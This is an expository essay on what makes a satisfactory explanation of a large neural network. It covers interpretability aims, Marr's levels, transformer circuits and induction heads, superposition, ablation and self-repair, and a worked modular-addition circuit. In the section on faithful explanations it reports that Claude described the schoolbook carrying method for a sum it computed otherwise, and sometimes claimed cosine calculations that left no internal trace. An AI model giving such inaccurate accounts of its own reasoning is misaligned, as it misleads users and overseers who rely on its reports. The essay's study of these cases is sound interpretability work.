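# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a large neural network

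## Who asks for an explanation of a neural network, and what they ask

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Their developers can look up any of the numbers and record every multiplication and addition that leads to a given answer, but in most cases they still cannot say why the network gave that answer and not another. What would they have to provide besides the numbers before anyone could reasonably call the network explained?

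Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that when a system like Claude summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He contrasts this with ordinary software, where a video-game character says a line because a person programmed it to.

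### What is inside a network

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and repeats this many times. The multipliers, called *weights*, stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called *activations*, change with the input. In a language model, software first cuts the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

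The weights come from *training*. A training program feeds text to the network, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well, and developers then train it further with rewards for the kinds of answer they prefer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn "but not what they learn", and no one decides what a particular weight is for.

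Most current chatbots use a *transformer*, a stack of layers that each contain attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total that passes up through the layers.

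Heads, linear layers and neurons (single units inside an MLP) are *components*, parts of the architecture that are easy to identify. What they do after training is harder to establish, partly because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that they take to represent something, such as a concept. A *circuit* is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by *intervention*, which means changing or removing an internal value and seeing how the output changes. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a trained network by the internal parts and causal steps that produce its outputs. *Explainability* is the broader aim of making outputs understandable to some audience, by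 any method.

Large neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size. Printed in 14-point type, a model with 200 billion weights would take up about 46 square miles, enough to cover San Francisco (SBS, *City-Sized Minds*, 2026). In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) grant that someone could in principle write out a language model completely, as one giant mathematical function. They argue that this description would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a specific context, because it does not trace which causal path led from the input to the output. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for restating what a model does as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication and treating that as an answer to how it works.

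A *full mechanistic account* of a network would correctly describe every part that matters to its behaviour and how those parts interact, so it would be much more than the giant function. Nobody has one for a large language model. Whether having one would satisfy the people who ask for explanations depends on what they are asking.

### Four questions about one answer

"Explain the model" can mean at least four things, and a single chatbot answer can show how they differ. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. Claude normally declines to answer, but after the researchers intervened on its activations, it quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

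Someone may want to know why the model produced *this output*. In this run, the model answered instead of refusing because the researchers had switched on features that normally accompany a known answer, and those features suppressed the refusal. This doesn't explain why the answer was chess rather than tennis.

Someone may instead ask *how the model does this kind of task in general*, in this case how it comes to answer some questions about people and refuse others. The researchers found a circuit that is on by default and leads to a statement that the model has too little information. A name such as Michael Jordan activates a competing "known entity" feature, which inhibits the default circuit, and the model answers. This explanation covers many prompts and does not depend on the one about Batkin.

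A third person asks *why training produced a model that sometimes makes things up*. Anthropic's answer is that training on next-token prediction encourages this because the model must always guess, and that later training against it works well but imperfectly. One could give that answer without examining the network's internals.

The remaining question is *what the model will do in new situations*. The circuit suggests that we can expect misfires on names familiar enough to activate the "known entity" feature but attached to no other information, and the researchers found that such misfires occur without any intervention. This prediction is useful but loose, because it identifies a risky kind of name without listing specific names. The researchers also caution that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes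 a person some hours to work through.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after GPT-5.1's launch, and that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7 percent of those mentions but only 2.5 percent of responses. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI used its coding agent to compare training outputs with and without the creature words, and found a reward signal that scored outputs with them higher. This convincingly explains why training produced the habit, using only outputs and scores, but it doesn't show which circuits produce the creature words. The explanation also came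 after OpenAI had set the rewards without realising their effect, and after the habit had spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting.

### Who tends to ask which

Different people tend to ask different questions. A user who has read a surprising answer mostly wants to know why the model gave it and whether to rely on it. Someone refused a loan also wants the reason for the decision, but has more at stake and usually wants to change or dispute it. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments as a field where these models cannot be used because the law requires explainable decisions and the models are opaque. Regulators care about single decisions when someone complains, but much of their work concerns whether a system treats groups fairly and whether it will keep behaving acceptably once it is on the market. Developers ask all four questions, but for a bug like the goblins they look first at the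 training history, because that is what they can change.

Scientists are the most likely to care about the general mechanism for its own sake. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who form hypotheses, test them and refine a theory over time. It places mechanistic interpretability with the theorists. Barez and colleagues add that a network trained on chess or Go may contain solutions its developers never anticipated, so a researcher can hope to learn from it as well as check it. In the same survey, some specialist groups pursue complete causal understanding, others want safety interventions that work without it, and others study how a model changes during training.

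Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers routinely called models interpretable even though "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and covered several distinct ideas. He grouped the motives he found in the literature into five: trust, the discovery of causes in the world, transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. He linked them by arguing that people ask for an interpretation when the score a model optimises does not fully capture what they care about. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but only some of that can be expressed as a number.

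Lipton shows that trust, one of these aims, can mean different things. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is enough, and interpretability adds nothing. But accuracy on a test set does not justify confidence that the model will do well on the real objective in conditions unlike the training data. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a *lower* risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, since hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who asked why a patient scored low could get a true answer ("because of the asthma") and still be badly misled about whether to use the model for triage, where a low score would mean less care.

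Lipton also divided the methods into two families. The first aims at transparency, meaning some understanding of how the model works. He distinguished three kinds: a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time; each input, weight and operation has an intuitive meaning; or the training procedure is well understood, for instance through a proof that it always reaches the same solution. The second family consists of post-hoc explanations, which convey something useful without necessarily showing how the model works, as when a diagnostic system points to similar past cases. Simple models are not automatically transparent, since a linear formula with enough terms is as hard to hold in mind as a network. Lipton observed that humans are not transparent in any of these senses, yet they explain their actions to one another all the time.

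### Marr's levels and the pocket calculator

A different ambiguity is what kind of description an answer should use, and a scheme from neuroscience helps with it. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. The *computational* level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The *algorithmic* level describes the representations and procedures that reach or approximate that solution. The *implementation* level describes how those representations and procedures are physically realised. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) retells Marr's example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items go through in, and this expectation comes from the rules of arithmetic rather than from how the machine works.

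A pocket calculator illustrates the three levels equally well. At the computational level, it adds, and the rules of addition determine what the display should show. At the algorithmic level, it stores numbers in binary and adds them column by column, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it consists of transistors and voltages. Which level provides the explanation depends on what needs explaining. If the display is blank, a dead battery may be the cause. If 1 ÷ 3 × 3 comes out as 0.9999999, the cause is the limited number of digits the calculator keeps, which neither the laws of arithmetic nor the physics of transistors would reveal.

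For a language model, the computational level is the easiest to describe, because people wrote the training objective. Ku and colleagues illustrate the value of this level with an experiment on GPT-4, a 2023 model. When asked to count the letters in a list, the model was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder, but 30 presumably appears more often in text, and a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely string. That expectation had been derived from the training objective, without examining the model's weights.

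The puzzle about readable numbers arises at the algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, one can apply Marr's scheme to a trained network only trivially, by calling the lists of numbers its representations and the whole run from input to output its algorithm. An engineer chose the calculator's algorithm and can produce the design, but researchers have to discover the one a network uses. They do not entirely agree on which level their findings belong to. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, while other researchers treat them as a route to the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) holds that understanding ultimately requires all three levels, though perhaps not within a single study. Marr's three levels are one way to specify the *level of explanation*,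 which here means how coarse a description is, from single weights through algorithms to goals and beliefs.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A user can ask a chatbot how it did a sum, but the reply may be wrong. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, and found parallel paths. One estimates the total, another determines the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, the reply describes the standard school method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those that people write, and had to develop its way of adding separately.

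An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network did to reach its output. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is highly plausible but unfaithful, while a complete printout of the relevant activations would be faithful but convince no one. The same model can give both faithful and unfaithful accounts. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written reasoning matched features inside the model for the intermediate step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model.

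Lipton had raised the same worry about the right to an explanation that European regulations then proposed. He asked how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not "merely appeasing". He thought a useful explanation would have to make claims that could turn out false, and give the affected person some way to contest them. A reader of the schoolbook answer can't easily contest it, because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

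### Five views of what would satisfy

One view is that explaining a network means finding its mechanism, the parts and causal steps that produce its outputs. Another is that a trained network is too intricate to summarise, and that only its training recipe (the architecture, data, objective and learning procedure) is short enough for a person to understand. Some researchers and philosophers look for explanations at a higher level than circuits, in descriptions that leave out most of the internal detail. Others count whatever correctly answers a particular person's question as an explanation. A fifth view is that people mostly need *assurance*, evidence that a system will behave acceptably, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

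## From one linear layer to a whole transformer

All five views respond to the same difficulty: a person can understand every operation in a network without understanding what the network does. The smallest networks don't have this problem, but it grows as one adds nonlinear functions, then attention heads that feed into one another, then more layers.

### One linear layer

A linear layer turns a list of numbers x into another list y = Wx, where W is a table of weights. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A layer with two inputs and two outputs might compute y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − 3x₂.

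We can state exactly what each of these weights does. Because of the −3, raising x₂ by one lowers y₂ by three, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. The output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs, so anyone who knows the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can work out the output for every other input. The *singular value decomposition* splits any such table into independent channels, each of which picks out one pattern in the input, scales it by a fixed strength, and produces one pattern in the output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, more than anyone can remember, but we can answer almost any question about it with routine methods.

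Stacking linear layers makes a network neither more capable nor harder to understand, because the stack is equivalent to a single linear layer. If the first layer computes h = W₁x and the second computes y = W₂h, then y = W₂W₁x, and W₂W₁ is a single table of weights. A hundred linear layers can be multiplied into one table in the same way.

### Two units that compute XOR

Real networks apply a nonlinear function between their linear layers, which prevents the collapse. A common choice, relu, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. With it, a network can compute functions that no linear layer can, such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. For any weighted sum, with or without an added constant, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For XOR, the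 first total is 0 and the second is 2.

Two relu units are enough to compute XOR on binary inputs x₁ and x₂. Let h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ equals the number of inputs that are 1, and h₂ is nonzero only when both are. The output combines them to compute XOR, which neither column matches on its own. Without relu, the same weights would give the linear formula y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which outputs 2 for (0, 0) instead of 0.

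The inputs no longer have fixed effects either. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1, so you can't describe the effect of x₁ without specifying x₂.

The whole network is still easy to understand here because the table has only four rows. Each relu unit is either on or off, and for each on/off pattern the network again follows a linear formula. Two units have at most four patterns, while a thousand have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, although an actual network reaches only some of them.

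### Transformers small enough to read

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took a similar step-by-step approach to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They left out the MLPs, ignored some smaller details such as normalisation, and trained models with zero, one and two layers of attention heads.

A zero-layer model uses one table, W_E, to turn the current token into a list of numbers, and another, W_U, to turn that list into a score for every possible next token. Both steps are linear, so they again collapse into a single table, W_U W_E, with an entry for every pair of tokens. At best, this table records how likely each token is to follow each other token, so that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". The model cannot use any earlier text in its prediction.

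Attention heads carry that earlier information, and Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work separates into two matrices. The *query-key* matrix determines where information comes from. It scores every pair of a current token and an earlier token, and the softmax function converts those scores into shares of attention that add up to one. The *output-value* matrix determines how much the attended token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. How much attention a token gets depends on both tokens, but for a given amount of attention, its effect on the prediction depends only on the attended token.

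In a one-layer model, one can multiply out both matrices so that each row and column corresponds to a token. Each head then amounts to a large collection of *skip-trigrams*, rules that connect an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one. One rule the researchers found makes "nes" more likely after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied earlier tokens into places where they might plausibly recur.

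The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is a good mechanistic explanation because it derives a specific error from the weights and shows why a single head could not avoid it.

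Elhage and colleagues thought they understood the one-layer model in the way someone understands a giant linear regression or a large database, and wrote that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery". But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded matrix has around 2.5 billion entries, and they described the result as "a giant pile of cards". So even when a model's heads don't interact, someone can know how every prediction comes about and still be unable to hold the model in their head.

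### What two heads do together

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this *composition* and distinguish three forms. The first head's output can affect the second head's queries (what it matches on from the current position), its keys (what it matches against at earlier positions), or its values (the information it moves). Without composition, the second layer would only add more skip-trigrams.

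The most important result was the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again later. In the first layer, one head attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of the first "urs" carries the information that "D" preceded it. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current "D" with this information, attends to the position of "urs", and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

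A table of skip-trigrams can do this only for combinations it already contains. To test the difference, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

Neither head could do this alone. The first-layer head attends to the previous token and has no particular connection with repetition, while the second-layer head depends on the information that the first has moved. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who overlooked the composition would totally misunderstand the role of the previous-token head. Similarly, describing h₁ in the XOR network as counting the ones is correct but doesn't indicate what the output will be.

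After publication, the researchers found a bug in the software behind one diagram of these interactions, and the corrected version showed more composition than they had thought. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The main account of induction still held, but the researchers had initially missed some connections between parts, even in a model with two layers and no MLPs.

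### Counting the paths

Because each head adds its output to the running total, we can expand the model's equation into a sum of separate paths from the input tokens to the output scores. At each layer, a path either skips the layer or goes through one of its H heads, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths.

Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths: one that skips both layers, 24 that go through a single head, and 144 that go through a head in each layer. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That gives 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, which would take roughly 738,000 years to examine at one per second.

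This calculation leaves out the MLPs and holds the attention patterns fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the patterns as running the model twice, first to record where every head attends and then with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. In normal operation, however, earlier layers help determine the attention patterns of later ones, as they do for induction heads, so how much each path contributes depends on the text. The MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their nonlinear functions rule out this kind of expansion.

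The task may also be easier than the number of paths suggests, because many paths may contribute almost nothing. When Elhage and colleagues removed the combined effect of all two-head paths from their two-layer model, by running it repeatedly with saved outputs, its predictions got only slightly worse. They suspected that such paths might matter much more in larger models. Running the 144 heads also computes the sum over all paths in far fewer steps. The number of paths is a strong reason not to examine them one at a time, but we can't tell from it whether a few paths account for most of the model's output.

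### Superposition

One proposed reason single neurons respond to unrelated concepts is *superposition*, in which a network overlaps features so that it can represent more of them than it has independent numbers to store them in.

A network can store three features in two numbers by assigning each feature one of three arrows of length one, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart. The network stores a feature by adding its arrow to the total, and reads it by measuring how far the total points along that arrow. If only feature A is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. After relu they become 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers A perfectly. If A and B are active together, both come out at half strength. If all three are active, their arrows cancel and all three readings are 0.

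The scheme therefore works well as long as features are rarely active at the same time. Lists of thousands of numbers have room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another. But neither of the two stored numbers represents a single feature. If A's arrow lies along the first axis, the first number changes whenever A, B or C becomes active, so no single concept describes it.

Elhage and colleagues had reason to expect crowding in real transformers, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running total has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers up to that point outnumber the dimensions they communicate through by 100 to one. The team had little success interpreting MLP neurons and suspected that superposition was the reason. In notes from February 2023, Chris Olah, a co-author, reported that other researchers had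 found that typical neurons respond to multiple things, and that a follow-up paper had demonstrated superposition in toy models. He also reported that rival theories had appeared. The toy example above proves that superposition is possible, but how much of a large model's complexity it accounts for is a separate empirical question.

### What happens after removing a part

One way researchers test what a part does is to remove it. In the XOR network, setting h₂ to zero makes the output for (1, 1) 2 instead of 0, which shows that h₂ prevents this error. In a large language model, the same test can give a misleading result.

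*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled a layer by replacing its output with what it had produced for other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's chosen token. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when they disable the layer and let the rest of the model respond.

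For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose information they might need. When the researchers disabled the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs that normally lowered the leading token's score also lowered it less. Around the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

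Individual heads show something similar. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training text. They found that the model partly offset the removal of many heads, even heads in the last layer, which have no later attention heads or MLPs to take over. They attributed part of this repair to the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the running total before the model computes its scores. Removing one contribution changes the scale and hence the weight of everything that remains.

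The term "repair" suggests that some components respond to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes this. Suppose component A adds 10 to a score and component B always subtracts 70 percent of whatever A adds, so the total is 3. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. Someone who expected it to fall by 10 might conclude that B had compensated, although B followed the same rule all along.

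Complete removal can't separate these possibilities, because it tests only one level of damage. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the signal gradually. In each of four models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' values in steps from their normal level towards their level for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. If some later component switched on only after a certain amount of damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, but it should follow a straight line if the component always offset a fixed share of the signal.

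Straight lines fitted the relationship between the signal and later units' contributions well. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a contribution that reliably rose or fell with it, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons even in the undisturbed model. The researchers fitted each line to three levels of disturbance and then tested it at two new levels. Within each family of models, the lines' predictions had a typical error of at most 9 percent of the unit's range.

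McGrath and colleagues also described the compensation in their model as approximately linear, which fits this account. But Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one true-or-false task, at a single token, on units they chose for their connection to words about truth. They also checked a known group of heads in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same rule. Their explanation is better supported for these cases, but it is not yet clear whether it covers the attention layers that McGrath and colleagues saw taking over.

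On either account, the effect of removing a component depends on what the others do, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that the component was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the others may be more likely to compensate when the removed component is more important.

### An exact linear description of one prediction

Despite all these interactions, one can rewrite a large language model's prediction as an exact linear calculation. Golden (2025) did this in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* for several open models, the largest of which was Qwen 3 14B, with about 14 billion parameters.

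The method extends the idea of freezing attention patterns to every nonlinear step. Many nonlinear functions in these models multiply their input by a number that depends on that input. The activation function Swish, for example, multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. For a given text, Golden records this multiplier and holds it constant, which makes the step linear. He does the same with the attention shares and the number by which normalisation divides. The whole model then reduces, for that text, to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's numbers by its matrix and adding the results gives the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

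These matrices are large. In Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, each token has 3,072 numbers, so an eight-token text needs eight matrices with a combined 75 million entries, which take about ten seconds to compute. But the matrices are much simpler than their size suggests, because one or a few channels of the singular value decomposition dominate each one. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden translated the strongest channels back into words and found terms such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", along with likely next words.

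The very low error confirms that Golden derived his matrices correctly, but it can't show that they explain the prediction. For any nonzero list of inputs and any list of outputs, some matrix turns the inputs into the outputs, just as multiplying by 3 turns 2 into 6, whatever process produced the 6. Golden's matrices deserve more attention than an arbitrary matrix that fits because he derives them from the model's weights and the multipliers it used.

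Their main limitation is that they apply to only one text. Golden notes that the matrices would be "extremely different" for a nearby input, and he has to recompute them for every sequence. The XOR network has the same problem. For the input (1, 1), both units are on and the network follows y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which correctly gives 0. The same formula gives 2 for (0, 0), where the network outputs 0. Knowing when the formula applies requires knowing when the units switch on, which freezing them leaves out.

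An equivalent linear map can therefore help explain why the model produced a particular output, by showing how each token contributed given the attention shares and multipliers the model used. It doesn't explain how the text led to those values. It also can't predict what the model would have done with a different text, so one would have to run the model again on that text to find out.

Golden proposes computing the maps for many predictions and looking for patterns across them, which he describes as difficult but tractable. He offers some early evidence that the maps carry over to other texts. He took a matrix computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, given a sentence about visiting Arizona, described the bridge as a hiking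 trail in the Grand Canyon. These pilot results, with one example per model, show that the matrices capture something reusable but not how much.

### What "emergent" can mean

In machine learning, an *emergent* ability is usually one that seems to appear suddenly as models get larger or train for longer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that some of these jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. If a model's score improves smoothly but researchers record only whether it is above a pass mark, the ability can seem to jump from absent to present. In other cases a new mechanism does form, and Zhao gives induction heads as an example.

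That debate compares different models, or one model at different times. "Emergent" can also describe how a single finished model's behaviour relates to its parts. It may mean that the behaviour is *hard to derive* from the parts, or that the parts *do not determine* it. Philosophers usually call the first weak emergence and the second strong emergence.

The evidence in this section supports only the weak kind. McGrath and colleagues observe that for a neural network, unlike most systems that scientists study, we know the causal model "with complete certainty", down to individual parameters. The weights and the input text determine every internal value and the probability of every next token, though the program may then use those probabilities to pick a token at random. Nothing about path counts, superposition or compensation suggests that anything else is involved.

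It does matter what one counts as the parts. If we keep h₁ and h₂ from the XOR network unchanged but change the output to y = h₁ − h₂, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the network computes OR instead of XOR. The units alone therefore don't determine the network's behaviour, but the units and their connections together do, and a full mechanistic account must include both.

How hard it is to derive a model's behaviour from its weights depends partly on the method. Reading a one-layer model's raw weights would reveal very little, but Elhage and colleagues multiplied them out and got readable rules about tokens. In the two-layer model, they recognised how two kinds of attention head work together, and could then explain predictions on random sequences that no list of word pairs could account for. Those models had no MLPs, and researchers don't yet know whether the behaviour of a large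 language model has a comparably short derivation.

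## The view that the mechanism is the explanation

The account of induction heads is persuasive because it identifies two parts, describes what each does, and shows how the second depends on the first. Philosophers of science call this a mechanistic explanation. People who hold the first of the five views think explaining a network means giving accounts of this kind, ideally for everything it does.

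### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) is the best-known modern statement of the idea. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a nerve cell signals to its neighbour, an electrical pulse reaches the end of the cell, calcium flows in, small sacs release a chemical, and the chemical binds to receptors on the next cell. This sequence explains the second cell's response without citing a law of nature, which many earlier philosophers had thought every scientific explanation needed.

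The same paper calls an incomplete description a *schema* if scientists could fill in the missing detail, and a *sketch* if nobody yet knows how to. Most published accounts of large networks are sketches.

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) argues that an explanation must do more than predict accurately. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that predict the shape of a nerve impulse very well. In Craver's view, the equations did not explain the impulse by themselves, because they described how easily ions cross the cell's membrane at each moment without identifying what lets them through. Later research showed that ions pass through channels in the membrane.

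He also proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Researchers should be able to alter the behaviour of the whole by changing the part, and alter the part by changing what the whole is doing. The unit h₂ in the XOR network meets both conditions. Setting it to zero changes the output for (1, 1), and changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1) switches it on.

Kästner and Crook brought this tradition to AI in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They observe that most explainability research uses a divide-and-conquer strategy. For example, one method highlights the pixels that mattered for one image, and another fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input. They argue that these partial explanations don't together give an understanding of how the trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this functional understanding. They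 recommend that researchers coordinate their methods as biologists do when working out how an organism functions.

Safety may not require functional understanding, since doctors have used general anaesthetics for well over a century without agreeing on how they work. But anaesthetists treat patients much like those in earlier trials, while people give chatbots tasks that no one has tested. In those tasks, knowing how the network's parts fit together could reveal a danger that its past performance doesn't.

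### What makes an explanation of a network mechanistic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be *model-level*, meaning it explains the network itself and not the product around it. It must be *ontic*, meaning it refers to things really present in the network. It must also be *causal-mechanistic*, following the steps from input to output, and *falsifiable*, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins was true and useful but wouldn't qualify, because it traced the habit to a reward signal and not to steps inside the trained model.

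They also distinguish two standards of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, over a specified range of inputs. A lookup table with the four correct answers to XOR meets the first standard but not the second, because it never computes h₁ or h₂.

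A complete copy of the network would meet both standards perfectly, so an explanation needs more than faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie explanation to compression. A pendulum's position over time takes many numbers to record, but an equation and a starting position reproduce all of them. They add that not every compression helps, since a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the file inside it.

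This leads to what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true. They start from the fact that a network can do well on new data only by picking up regularities in its training data. Regularities make data compressible, so a network that generalises should contain structure that has a short description.

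The argument makes it likely that there is something to find, but it doesn't establish that a person could understand it, as the zip file example shows. Its proponents also grant that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so even a true principle might cover only part of what a model does. The best support for their optimism comes from networks that researchers have taken apart.

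### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50 the correct answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network saw 30 percent of them in training. At first it only memorised these, but after much longer training it answered the remaining pairs correctly too.

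Adding in this way is like moving the hand of a clock with 113 hours. The network represents each number a as points on circles, with coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of times the hand goes round as a runs through all 113 values. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the network relies on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The network then combines products of the separate waves to get cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)), using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. The output weights use the same kind of identity to compare the sum with every candidate answer c. The score, or *logit*, for c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

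A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its argument is zero or a whole number of turns. If c is the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five waves peak together. For any other c, each wave falls short of 1 by an amount that depends on its frequency. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50, with all five waves weighted equally for simplicity.

| Candidate c | Distance from the correct answer | Score from k = 14 alone | Score from all five |
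|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 16 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

With one frequency, 45 scores almost as high as 37, because eight steps at frequency 14 bring the hand nearly back to where it started. The other four waves don't line up at 45. With all five, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16 and scores 2.59.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues had several independent kinds of evidence for this. The five frequencies stood out in the network's weights, and the formula accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the logits. They also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions considerably worse, while removing everything else slightly improved them. That second result is hard to explain unless the formula captured what the network used and left out mostly noise.

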